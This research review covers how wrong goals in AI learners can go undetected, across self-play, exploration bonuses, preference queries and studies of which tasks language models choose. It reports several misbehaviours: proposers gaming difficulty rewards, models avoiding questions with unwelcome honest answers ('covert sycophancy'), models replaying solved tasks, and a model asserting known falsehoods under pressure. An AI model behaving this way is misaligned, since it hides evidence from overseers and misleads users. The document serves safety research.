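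*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) reports much earlier narrowing in R-Zero, a self-play system for mathematics. R-Zero has no outside check on answers, and its proposer is rewarded most when the solver's answers to a problem disagree. Nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second of five rounds. Standard measures of repeated wording and novelty stayed flat throughout, so they did not show that the proposer was recycling a small set of templates.

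A wrong goal can easily go unnoticed if all the problems come from a few templates. A model with any proxy goal that works on those templates will keep earning full reward, and an overseer who samples the problems may still think they look varied. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, likewise warn that narrowing doesn't show up immediately in test scores. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) sensibly records measures of problem quality but keeps them out of the rewards and filters, so that the model can't learn to satisfy them.

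Narrowing may also undo corrections that training has already made. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) points out that training controls a solver's errors only on its current problems, so the solver may forget how to solve others. Keeping old problems in use seems to help. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), removing a store of reference problems lowered average accuracy from 81.6% to 72.9%.

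### What keeps the problems varied and correct

Bailey and colleagues added a *guide*, a copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem for clarity and relevance to a target. The guide kept the share of "A or B" conclusions among the generated theorems close to the share among the target theorems. But its standard came from the researchers, who read the generated theorems, noted what was wrong with them and wrote the guide's instructions accordingly.

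In each batch, Dineen and colleagues blocked a random selection of the word fragments the proposer could use, so that it couldn't settle on fixed phrasings. With 8-billion-parameter models, blocking 25% of the fragments raised the solver's average score from 39.4 to 43.8. With 4-billion-parameter models, blocking 25% lowered the score from 38.3 to 36.5, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3.

The restriction made the problems more varied but not more reliable. With or without it, the proposer's own answer was right for 56% to 81% of problems in the first round, but for only 32% to 39% in the last. When the solver's answers disagree, the problem may be hard, or it may make no sense.

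*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses formal verification to address correctness. The proposer writes mathematical specifications of what a program must do, and the solver trains only on programs that a verifier has proved to meet them. Training on all of the solver's programs instead lowered first-attempt success by between 51.5% and 55.2% on three test sets. Continually changing the examples shown to the proposer made its problems more varied, with 45.3% of them unique, compared with 29.3% when the examples stayed the same.

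A reference set gives the proposer a target from outside the training loop. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer more for a problem if training on it would change the solver in a similar direction to training on 32 human-written mathematics problems, which the proposer never sees. Average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher in coding and 2.7 higher in mathematics than with Absolute Zero's reward. In mathematics, Absolute Zero's reward had done no better than leaving the proposer's role untrained.

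The proposer must not be shown the reference. In a version of the same method for theorems, the proposer was shown its reference theorem, and by the 75th round, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies. A penalty for similarity suppressed the copying.

It also matters whether a filter depends on the solver's answers. In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note that a proposer rewarded for medium difficulty can write ill-posed problems that only appear to be medium difficulty, so they reward only problems that pass a validity check. Part of this check requires the solver's most common answer to match the proposer's reference answer. This should catch many faulty problems, but it also rejects any sound problem that the solver usually gets wrong, including those that would reveal a consistent error. Pu and colleagues' filter used Python instead, so the solver's mistakes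 did not affect which programs counted as valid.

### Problems with no answer to check

All of these experiments measured whether answers were correct or problems were varied, not what a model values or intends. A solver can agree on wrong outputs without having any wider ambition. Zhao and colleagues did report that a Llama model trained with their method occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". They presented an example and called for safety-aware training, but did not test whether self-play had caused the behavior.

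The remedies that worked best also depend on a tool that can check whether an answer is right. Python can check what a program prints, but no comparable tool can check whether a reply flatters its reader. Even a formal verifier only proves that a program meets its specification, so it can't detect that the specification is wrong.

Another language model could act as the judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine such judges on 150 examples designed to mislead them with length, formatting or a confident tone. Without written criteria, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%. With criteria, it ranged from 64% to 84%, so even the best judge was wrong about one time in six. These error rates come from judging replies and don't carry over directly to filtering programs. But in Pu and colleagues' experiment, the solver's accuracy collapsed at a leak rate somewhere between 20% and 40%, and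 a judge that errs this often might not keep the leak rate in a self-play loop low enough to prevent that.

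## Do exploration bonuses lead a learner to the revealing situations?

If a learner rarely attempts the tasks that would expose a wrong goal, an obvious remedy is to reward it for trying unfamiliar things. An *exploration bonus* is extra reward for reaching situations that are new, surprising or informative by some measure. The total reward becomes

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\eta\,r_{\text{bonus}},$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the bonus counts. The bonus in the UCB1 bandit algorithm is similar, and it partly offsets the tendency to drop an option after a bad start.

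Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe several kinds of bonus. A *count-based* bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. A common form is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to situation $s$.

A *surprise* bonus is large when the learner predicted badly. If the learner's forecast gave observation $o$ a probability of $q(o)$, one version of the bonus is

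$$-\log_2 q(o).$$

*Empowerment* measures how much the learner's actions $A$ can influence what it observes next, $O$. It is the largest value, over all ways of choosing actions, of

$$I(A;O)=H(O)-H(O\mid A),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

An *information-gain* bonus is the drop in the learner's uncertainty about how the world works. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts and $D$ for the data so far, a new observation $o$ earns

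$$H(\theta\mid D)-H(\theta\mid D,o).$$

In a noisy environment, a learner can keep being surprised without gaining information. Every flip of a fair coin carries one bit of surprise, but a learner that already knows the coin is fair learns nothing from it. Caron and colleagues prove that information-gain bonuses fade to zero as the learner becomes certain about its environment. Bonuses based on prediction error may never fade, and a persistent bonus can distract the learner from its task.

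### A machine with an alarm

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a small environment to examine whether maximising such a bonus yields the most useful evidence. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the learner makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches its display off. In play mode, the display stays on, and each button press produces a digit that depends on the button and a random colour. The learner already knows the rule that determines the digits, and it can observe the alarm in both modes.

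Inspecting gives strictly better evidence than playing. A learner that inspects can produce the same kind of record as playing by copying down the alarm's behaviour and simulating the display with coin flips. The play record doesn't determine the inspection report, because an alarm that has been silent so far might still ring later. Any method of guessing the report from the play record has an error of at least one half in some possible world. If the learner inspects with probability $s$, the smallest achievable worst-case error is $(1-s)/2$, however long it keeps watching.

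Now suppose the learner maximises a count bonus. Every observation in this environment has one of four labels, and an observation earns $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ if its label has come up $N$ times before. Seeing the same label $n$ times earns at most $2\sqrt n$ in total, so it pays to spread observations over several labels. After inspection, nearly every observation has the label 0. The only possible exceptions are the initial report and the single ring. Over $H$ steps, the learner therefore earns at most

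$$2\sqrt H+2.$$

In play mode, it can press a button that gives label 2 or 3 at every display step, which earns at least

$$2\sqrt{2H-4}-4.$$

At 64 steps, these bounds are 18 for inspecting and about 18.3 for playing. At 1,000 steps, they are about 65 and 85. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection. The switch may happen at a shorter horizon, since 64 is just where their bounds make the proof easy.

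The surprise bonus fails for a different reason. In both modes, the first observation carries two bits of surprise on average, because the learner considers all four labels equally likely. The inspection report therefore earns no extra bonus for answering the open question. Afterwards, the random colour in play mode adds one bit at every display step, while the blank display adds none. Play mode therefore scores higher whenever later rewards are discounted, even slightly.

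Empowerment also favours play. When the display is active, the choice of button determines the digit, which gives the learner one bit of empowerment at each display step. The choice has no effect on a blank display. The learner keeps its control over an active display even when it has nothing more to learn from the display.

### Bonuses that reward better evidence

A learner that maximises information gain inspects over any finite horizon and under any discount. But if the bonus is summed forever without a discount, both modes yield exactly two bits. The learner starts with two bits of uncertainty, and watching the alarm for long enough removes nearly all of it on average. The worst-case error remains one half, because at any finite time some possible alarm is still to come.

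This tie requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that with finitely many possible worlds, each with a positive starting probability, total information gain rises with every strict improvement in the evidence. If the least likely world has probability $a$, a method with an average error of $\varepsilon$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon/a$ in any world. With 16 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.1% allows at most 1.6% in any one of them. The alarm case has no least likely world, so a method's average error can be small even when its error in some worlds is large.

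The same guarantee covers the *Brier* bonus, which adds up the squared changes in the learner's probabilities, but it doesn't cover every measure of changing beliefs. In another example, the learner can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Without discounting, the bonuses are as follows.

| Bonus | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
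|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared change) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger (change in square roots, squared) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The absolute change in a single update can't exceed 2, so a learner can earn a larger total bonus from several small updates than from one large update that reveals everything. Both the absolute and Hellinger bonuses lead the learner to choose inspection in the alarm environment, so passing that test does not show that a bonus is reliable elsewhere.

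Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement for any set of possible worlds, but show that no general algorithm can compute scores of this kind. Complete exploration is also sometimes impossible. If a learner's first action can reveal either of two unknown bits, but seeing one rules out seeing the other, the learner can't see both, whatever the bonus.

These results describe policies that maximise each bonus exactly. A learner in training might inspect by accident and benefit from it, even if its bonus favours play.

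### Knowledge of the world and knowledge of the goal

In the alarm environment, the unknown is a fact about the world. A wrong goal is a mistake about what the designers wanted, which Viteri and colleagues do not consider. The corner-seeking mouse may know where the cheese and every wall are and what each move does, and still go to the corner.

Write $g$ for the intended goal and $h$ for everything the learner observes. If no observation depends on $g$, then

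$$I(g;h)=0$$

for every way of exploring. A learner could explore completely by Viteri and colleagues' standard and be no better informed about its designers' intentions. If the mouse observes a reward for cheese, however, a maze with moved cheese does provide evidence about the goal. One could then treat each candidate goal as a different possible world and apply the theorem above.

Even so, whether the bonus leads the mouse to such a maze depends on what it measures. Suppose the mouse has seen 10,000 mazes, 1% of them with cheese outside the corner. If the bonus counts exact layouts, almost every maze is new, so the mouse earns nothing extra for finding cheese outside the corner. If the bonus counts only whether the cheese is in the corner, the mouse earns $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, for a maze with cheese outside it, compared with about 0.01 for an ordinary one. The second count works far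 better, but a designer who knew to use it would already suspect that the corner matters.

Many recent methods use features that a model has learned for itself, which may omit whatever distinguishes the two goals. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in CoinRun. Their agent had been trained with the coin at the right end of the level and could ask an expert for its next move when it was uncertain. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of the level, and mostly asked at the far wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain about its actions, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged unusual observations.

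Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers to decide when to ask, using levels where the coin had been moved. One took the screen as input and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal features as input. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, typically near ledges, where many of the coins were. This is probably because the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. A novelty bonus based on those features would not register that the coin had moved.

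This is a concern for language models too. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) calculates novelty from a model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts this method to give a larger bonus to an answer whose hidden state points in a direction that the other answers barely cover. The bonus can reward a difference between two goals only if that difference shows up in the hidden states.

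Reaching a revealing situation also achieves little if nobody judges the behaviour there correctly. *ExTra* (2026) gives its novelty bonus only to answers that the existing scorer marks as correct. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers that are surprising by the model's own estimate, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the size of the original reward. Both restrictions sensibly discourage a model from producing strange wrong answers for the bonus, but they still rely on the original scorer to judge answers. When the right option is always A, as in Mishra and colleagues' training questions, a new line of reasoning that ends in "A" counts as both correct and novel.

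These language-model bonuses also reward new answers to the questions supplied, so they can't add a distinguishing question that the training set lacks.

### Asking about the reward

A learner can instead look for information about the reward. In a common setup, it shows a person two pieces of behaviour and asks which is better. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose the pair $Q$ whose answer $y$ should reveal the most about the reward model's parameters $\theta$:

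$$I(\theta;y\mid Q)=H(y\mid Q)-E_\theta[H(y\mid\theta,Q)].$$

The expected information gain from asking a person to compare two options is high when plausible reward models make confident but conflicting predictions about the answer. It is low when the models agree or when they all predict that the person will be unsure. Each answer gives at most one bit of information.

Suppose the mouse's learner considers "cheese" and "corner" equally likely to be the right goal. If it asks about two routes to cheese in the corner, the answer provides zero bits of information, because both goals predict the same preference. If it asks about a maze where one route leads to the cheese and the other to the corner, the answer provides about 0.71 bits, assuming each goal predicts a preference for the matching route with 95% probability. Like the regret-based curricula described earlier, this method selects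 tasks that distinguish between the goals, but it doesn't need the correct reward in advance.

This does require the learner to have some doubt. If it is already 99% sure that the corner is right, the same question is expected to yield only about 0.04 bits, and questions about trivial details may rank above it. Earlier training data can easily cause this kind of misplaced confidence.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this in robots that learn from human demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to their distance from a person. The method detects which features the demonstrations covered poorly and discards what the robot has learned about them before choosing questions. In simulation, this beat standard question selection by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, measured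 by the true reward of the behaviour the robot ranked highest. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature the robot was unsure about improved the results further.

The robot chose from a list of candidate features that the researchers supplied. If the list omits the feature that matters, better questions may not help. Suppose none of the mouse's candidate reward models mentions cheese. Every model then predicts an even split between two routes that differ only in whether they reach the cheese. The formula above assigns zero information to comparing these routes, so the learner has no reason to ask the one question whose answer would prove all its models wrong.

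Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared ways of choosing questions for simulated users of assistive robots. Their method, which chooses trials expected to reduce uncertainty across a whole set of close comparisons, needed about 413 questions to cut the error in predicted preferences to 10%. Choosing questions by information about the reward alone took 563, and choosing them at random took 958.

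The simulated users had nonlinear preferences, as when someone prefers a moderate amount of assistance to too little or too much. A linear reward model can only treat more assistance as always better or always worse. With the same careful choice of questions, its error levelled off above 10%. Leaving out outcomes that the users cared about sharply increased the error, while including irrelevant ones did only modest harm. At the highest number of outcomes tested, choosing questions only for their information about the reward also became worse than choosing them at random. Park and Collins suggest that this method favoured questions on which models disagreed because they were extrapolating from too little data.

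### Comparisons that teach little

Even a suitable reward model can learn slowly if the learner chooses the wrong comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses methods in which a language model repeatedly produces pairs of answers for a person to compare. These methods are *optimistic*, meaning they favour answers whose reward is uncertain but might be high.

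In Li and Yan's example, one answer is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. One existing method draws both answers in each pair from the current model. At first, the model picks answers at random, so the first pair has a 4/9 chance of omitting the good answer. If it does, the comparison leaves the good answer's reward completely uncertain. The method measures rewards against a baseline that, in this example, consists mostly of the good answer. Its most optimistic estimate therefore rates the good answer at zero and a bad one at the maximum.

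The updated model produces the good answer with a probability of at most $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It keeps comparing the two bad answers because it is unsure how they relate to the good one, but these comparisons can't resolve that. With a probability of at least 16%, the model's score stays at least 0.5 below the best possible for

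$$\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$$

rounds. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Always comparing new answers with those of a fixed, weak model has a different drawback. The new answer nearly always wins, so the comparisons don't show which of two strong answers is better. Li and Yan propose comparing the latest model's answers with the previous model's. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, though only in a simplified setting with a fixed set of answers and no prompts.

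The mouse's overseer could make the same mistake. An overseer who keeps comparing two routes to the corner will learn which is shorter, but not whether the mouse should go there.

### When the revealing situation is harmful

The learner gives up only an amusing display when it inspects the alarm. Other revealing situations are dangerous, and a count bonus is largest for events that have never happened, including accidents. Rewarding a robot that carries a knife for getting close to people would be a dangerous way to find out whether it avoids them.

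Merker and colleagues note that it is unsafe to run arbitrary robot movements without filtering out dangerous ones, but that a filtered robot shows people only acceptable behaviour. They cite evidence that reward models based on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. They therefore showed participants simulated movements. When they applied the method to a robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a cat, they also generated the movements in a simulated kitchen and learned the reward offline. A simulation makes it safe to ask people about bad behaviour, but it can only reveal mistakes that depend on something its builders included.

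Harmless exploration also takes people's time. Park and Collins assume each question takes two minutes, because a person has to try out the robot's new settings before comparing them. At that rate, reaching 10% error would take about 32 hours per user with random questions and nearly 14 hours with their method.

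## Which tasks do language models choose when they are given a choice?

Language models favour some tasks over others even without an exploration bonus to steer what they try. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurements of these preferences so far in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They gave 20 models from ten providers many choices between two tasks. Each time, the model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then had to start on that task.

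Economists call preferences inferred from choices like these *revealed* preferences, to distinguish them from the *stated* preferences that people report. Here, "preference" means a disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, a model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer, mostly from the website Quora. In the third, it chose between professional jobs from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off each of these replies after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), without telling the models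 beforehand.

### From choices to scores

The researchers turned the choices into scores with a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each option a single number and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference. They report the numbers on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. If option A appears first and option B second, the chance that the model picks A is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B+\alpha)/400}},$$

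where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two scores and $\alpha$ is the model's general leaning towards whichever option comes first. If $\alpha$ is zero, a lead of 200 points means that the model picks A about 76% of the time, and a lead of 600 means about 97%.

To find out what makes a question attractive, the researchers also had the models label 514 questions on 15 features, such as obscenity, emotional tone and how helpful an answer could be. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature adds or subtracts with the others held fixed.

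### What the models chose

When output lengths were matched, models usually picked the shorter version of a tedious task more often than the shorter version of a creative one. A general preference for less effort can't explain this difference, because the comparison holds length fixed. The difference grew with the models' general capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do. With so few models, the 0.58 correlation could be due to chance.

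This could matter for detecting a wrong goal. Suppose a model has learned to produce work that looks finished, and starts making up entries when a list gets long. A list of five conversions wouldn't reveal this, but a list of 160 might.

In the second experiment, all 20 models tended to avoid requests for recommendations or ethical judgments. They favoured requests to explain a concept or troubleshoot a problem. But nearly every model's favourite category was what the researchers call "leisure". To build it, they let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would prompt similar writing. Most of the free writing was contemplative, and memory and attention were among the most common themes. The 20 leisure questions were the only ones in the main set written by a language model, so their wording may explain part of their appeal.

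The models mostly agreed on which kinds of question to avoid. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 across question categories. They agreed less about jobs, with a median of 0.53 across industries, although professional, scientific and technical work generally ranked high and real estate ranked low.

More capable models also had stronger and more consistent preferences. They were less likely to choose in circles, for example by picking A over B, B over C and then C over A. Stronger preferences make a model more selective, so the tasks a capable model picks may be less representative of the tasks on offer.

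The table below shows each feature's average effect across the models. The last column gives that effect as the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise equal one, ignoring position.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer has a high risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
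| An honest answer is likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 6.5% |

The researchers had removed real questions that a filter flagged as harmful, so many of the worst cases never reached the models. The figures for harm and obscenity therefore don't show that models are more likely to avoid obscene questions than harmful ones.

### Avoiding unwelcome truths

The most relevant number here is −310, which is for questions that a model labelled as highly likely to have an honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear.

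As an illustration, suppose that 10% of the available questions are of this kind, and that a model repeatedly chooses from random pairs. In 1% of the pairs, both questions have unwelcome answers, so the model has to take one. In another 18%, exactly one does, and the model picks it about 14% of the time. The share among the questions it answers is therefore

$$0.01+0.18\times0.144\approx0.036,$$

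or 3.6%. Now suppose that the model chooses from a very long list, and that the odds between any two questions stay the same. An unwelcome question is then $10^{-310/400}$, or about 0.168, times as likely to be picked as an ordinary one, so the share falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.168}{0.1\times0.168+0.9}\approx0.018,$$

or 1.8%. By the exposure arithmetic given earlier, an overseer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one such question would need about 30 randomly assigned questions, about 80 chosen from pairs, or about 160 chosen from long lists. The 10% is invented, and the study offered only pairs, so the figure for long lists is an extrapolation.

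This avoidance is the closest thing to direct evidence that language models' own choices could hide a wrong goal. Suppose a model has learned to seek approval instead of honesty, a plausible result of training on users' ratings. If someone asks whether their business plan is sound, and it is, both goals lead to the same answer. The answers differ only if the plan is bad, when a model seeking approval would flatter the user and an honest one would deliver the bad news. Questions with unwelcome answers are therefore the distinguishing tasks for this proxy goal, and the models avoided them. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers built the link between a task's appeal and its power to expose a wrong goal, but here the link appeared in models that people already use.

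Wang and colleagues call the pattern "covert sycophancy". They suggest that training against the lavish praise earlier models gave users may have hidden the tendency, so that models now avoid a question instead of answering it with flattery. They argue that a helpful and honest model would have no aversion to such questions.

That last step goes too far, because the study measured which questions the models chose, not whether they would have answered the avoided ones dishonestly. A doctor who always tells patients the truth may still prefer the appointments with good news. A model might avoid these questions because it would answer them honestly and such answers tend to get low ratings. In that case the model would not be hiding dishonesty, although its choices could still leave people without answers they need.

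The models preferred questions written in a distressed tone, so they aren't simply avoiding unhappy people either. They seem to be avoiding something more specific about unwelcome answers.

The answers the models did give to such questions would only partly show how they would have answered the ones they avoided. If a model picks an unwelcome question mainly when the truth is easy to soften, those answers may look more honest than the missing ones would have been. A better test would assign the avoided questions and grade the answers for honesty. This report discusses that approach later, with other evaluation designs that take the choice away.

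### How position and labels affect the result

The order of the options strongly affected many models' choices. The extreme case was Llama 3.3 70B, whose $\alpha$ was 964 points on the professional jobs, equivalent to odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first job when the two are otherwise equally attractive. Other models favoured the second option. On the Quora questions, the average size of the order bias was 94 points for models that can reason before answering and 230 for those that don't.

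The feature effects above exclude this leaning, but it still affects a model's actual choices. If an unwelcome question is equally likely to come first or second, a leaning of 94 points raises the question's chance of being picked from about 14% to 16%, and a leaning of 230 points raises it to about 21%. Llama 3.3 70B's leaning of 483 points on these questions would raise it to about 37%. These figures assume that the average effect of −310 applies to each model, which won't be exactly true.

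A strong position bias makes a model worse at weighing up tasks, but when the options are in random order, it also brings the model's choices closer to a random sample. This makes the model more likely to attempt a task that would reveal a wrong goal. As models improve and lose this bias, their preferences may have more influence over which tasks they do.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. The 20 models agreed only moderately on them, with a *Krippendorff's alpha* of 0.57 across the 15 features. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It ranged from 0.30, for how ambiguous a question is, to 0.82.

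The −310 is based on each model's own labels, so Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the most common label for each question. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.64 across all features and differed most for obscene questions and unwelcome truths. The researchers think this strengthens their finding because it suggests that a model avoids a question it considers unwelcome even when other models disagree.

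Another explanation is that whatever makes a model avoid a question also makes it more likely to label the answer unwelcome, which would make the link between label and choice look stronger than it is. An overseer who used a different model to find the questions with unwelcome answers might also see less avoidance, because the two models would disagree about which questions those are.

The researchers warn that something correlated with a label may be causing the choices. For example, questions with unwelcome answers could tend to be about the asker's personal failings, and the study can't fully separate the two.

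### Repeating what already works

The choices in those experiments were separate, but a system that picks its own work usually remembers how earlier attempts went. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a game in which players learn to brew six potions. In each round, a player picks a potion, chooses ingredients in order and finds out whether the recipe was right. Each potion needs two or four ingredients, and some recipes share a hidden structure, so solving one helps with another.

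After a short practice phase, players had 144 rounds in which they could attempt any potion. They then took a test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. Nobody had told them about the test or offered a reward for learning the recipes.

The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. The people tended to work out one recipe after another and then often practised the potions in rotation. They got 40% of their attempts right in the free rounds and 64% right on the original six potions in the test.

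GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people in the free rounds, but their performance dropped sharply in the test. They preferred the easier potions and kept returning to one they had already solved. A player can score almost perfectly this way while knowing only one recipe in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured easy potions and repeated its choices, but did badly throughout. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched potions more often than people did and also performed poorly.

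Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It learned nearly all the recipes, chose easy potions about as often as people did and sometimes rotated through the set. But it spread its choices less evenly than people did, and its 50 runs differed less from one another than the people did.

The models that repeated one solution kept to tasks that had gone well before. The same habit would keep the corner-seeking mouse in mazes with cheese in the corner. In this game, the habit hid a lack of knowledge rather than a wrong goal. Repeating a solved potion wasn't clearly a mistake, since the models weren't told they would be tested on the others. Molinaro and colleagues call it "reward hacking", which seems a little harsh when the models had found a way to succeed and were given no reason to stop.

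The models were among the best available at the time of the study, but newer ones have since replaced them. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. When the researchers asked three of the models to think through each choice, all three did better in the free rounds, and the drop in test scores shrank for GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B. Gemini 2.5 Pro then repeated itself less than people do, while GPT-5's potion choices changed little.

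The conclusions did not change when GPT-5.4 later played the same on-screen game as the people. They also did not change in a separate goal-selection task, where most of the models again differed from people and Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the most similar to them.

### How framing, training and costs change the choice

A designer may not be able to fix these habits with small changes in wording. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, and then with invented words, the overall pattern held, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned more in the acrobatic version. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to act like the student participants had small and inconsistent effects, but it did make Gemini less repetitive.

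Changing a model's training data can have a larger effect. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The sets of documents described the same tasks but gave users different motives, such as mostly wanting to help others in one set and mostly wanting to exploit them in another.

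The researchers then made each copy choose between tasks, as in *AI Revealed Preferences*. The tasks would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. On the researchers' scale, the original model's preference for helping the user over a third party was 1.57. After training on stories of exploitative users, it fell to 0.15, or almost no preference. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

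Training on the documents changed which tasks the model chose and how readily it helped with requests it hadn't chosen, although the documents didn't reward any choice of task. On a scale of assistance, the model trained on documents about exploitative users scored lower than the original on harmless requests (0.79 against 0.87) and higher on malicious ones (0.27 against 0.03). An overseer who has measured what a model avoids would therefore need to measure it again after further training, even if that training has nothing to do with choosing tasks.

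Adding costs or rewards to choices can show how strong a preference is. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let Claude models move between four virtual rooms, each with 20 letters to read. One room held topics the model had earlier said it would like to discuss. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. Each model first toured all the rooms and saw the opening words of every letter. In some sessions it could then explore freely, and in others the researchers attached costs and rewards to its choices.

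The models' stated preferences correlated reliably with where they went, though the match was closer in some models and conditions than in others. A design like this could also help when evidence is missing because a model avoids some tasks. If a small reward gets a model to enter a room it usually avoids, designers may be able to restore the missing tasks without taking away its choice altogether. If even a large reward fails, they will have to assign the tasks.

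### Task preferences in system cards

Some developers now measure a model's task preferences before they release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes two such tests. They are in the chapter on model welfare because the company wants to avoid violating any meaningful preferences its models have.

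For the first test, the company generated families of tasks that varied in one respect, such as difficulty, harmfulness or stakes. It then measured how often the model picked each task over a fixed set of reference tasks. For the second, it offered the model pairs of realistic tasks in a 50-round tournament and used the results to give Elo ratings to 3,640 tasks.

In the first test, Mythos 5.1 preferred less harmful tasks, as all earlier Claude models had. It also strongly preferred tasks that call for invention and tasks where its decisions affect the outcome. It leaned towards high-stakes tasks more than Claude Opus 5 or Mythos 5 did. It slightly preferred harder tasks overall, but not the very hardest.

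The second test produced these favourites among the 20 highest-rated tasks for each model.

| Model | Kinds of task rated highest |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Serious ethical and personal dilemmas; AI introspection; inventing worlds and languages |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Everyday emergencies; debugging to a deadline; serious ethical dilemmas |
| Claude Opus 5 | Constrained mathematical work; creative writing and invented languages; AI alignment and self-report |
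| Claude Mythos 5 | Creative writing and invented languages; urgent mathematical and technical problems; AI alignment and introspection |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AI alignment and introspection; urgent mathematical and statistical problems; urgent creative and personal requests |

Every model gave its lowest ratings to harmful tasks, including covert sabotage, harassment and disinformation. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the model that followed in November, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the card's welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

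Ethical dilemmas rank at the top of this table, even though every model avoided ethical judgments in the Quora experiment. But the tasks were quite different. One of Sonnet 5's favourites involved a compliance officer at a drug company who had found evidence of concealment, which is far more specific and urgent than a typical Quora question. Elo ratings also depend on the other tasks on offer. A model that is reluctant to judge someone's ethics in one set of tasks may therefore still choose ethical problems in another.

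Because Claude models prefer tasks about alignment and introspection, letting one choose its own work might also give an overseer plenty of evidence about how it discusses its values but much less about how it handles the requests it ranks last.

Anthropic also tested what Mythos 5.1 would give up for changes to its own circumstances, such as the ability to end conversations. The model chose such a change over being more helpful in 25% of trades. The figure fell to 13% when the company excluded replies that argued the change would benefit users. The model almost never chose a change over preventing anything worse than a brief annoyance to people. These trades concern whole policies as well as single conversations, so they don't measure how often a model would end conversations if it could.

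Designers want models to avoid harmful tasks, but a model that always picks another task never shows whether it would refuse a harmful one. Avoiding unwelcome truths removes evidence in the same way. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports tests in which the model had no alternative task. Mythos 5.1 ranked harmful tasks last, as recent Claude models did, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than they did. It was also less honest under pressure than those models, and more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low.

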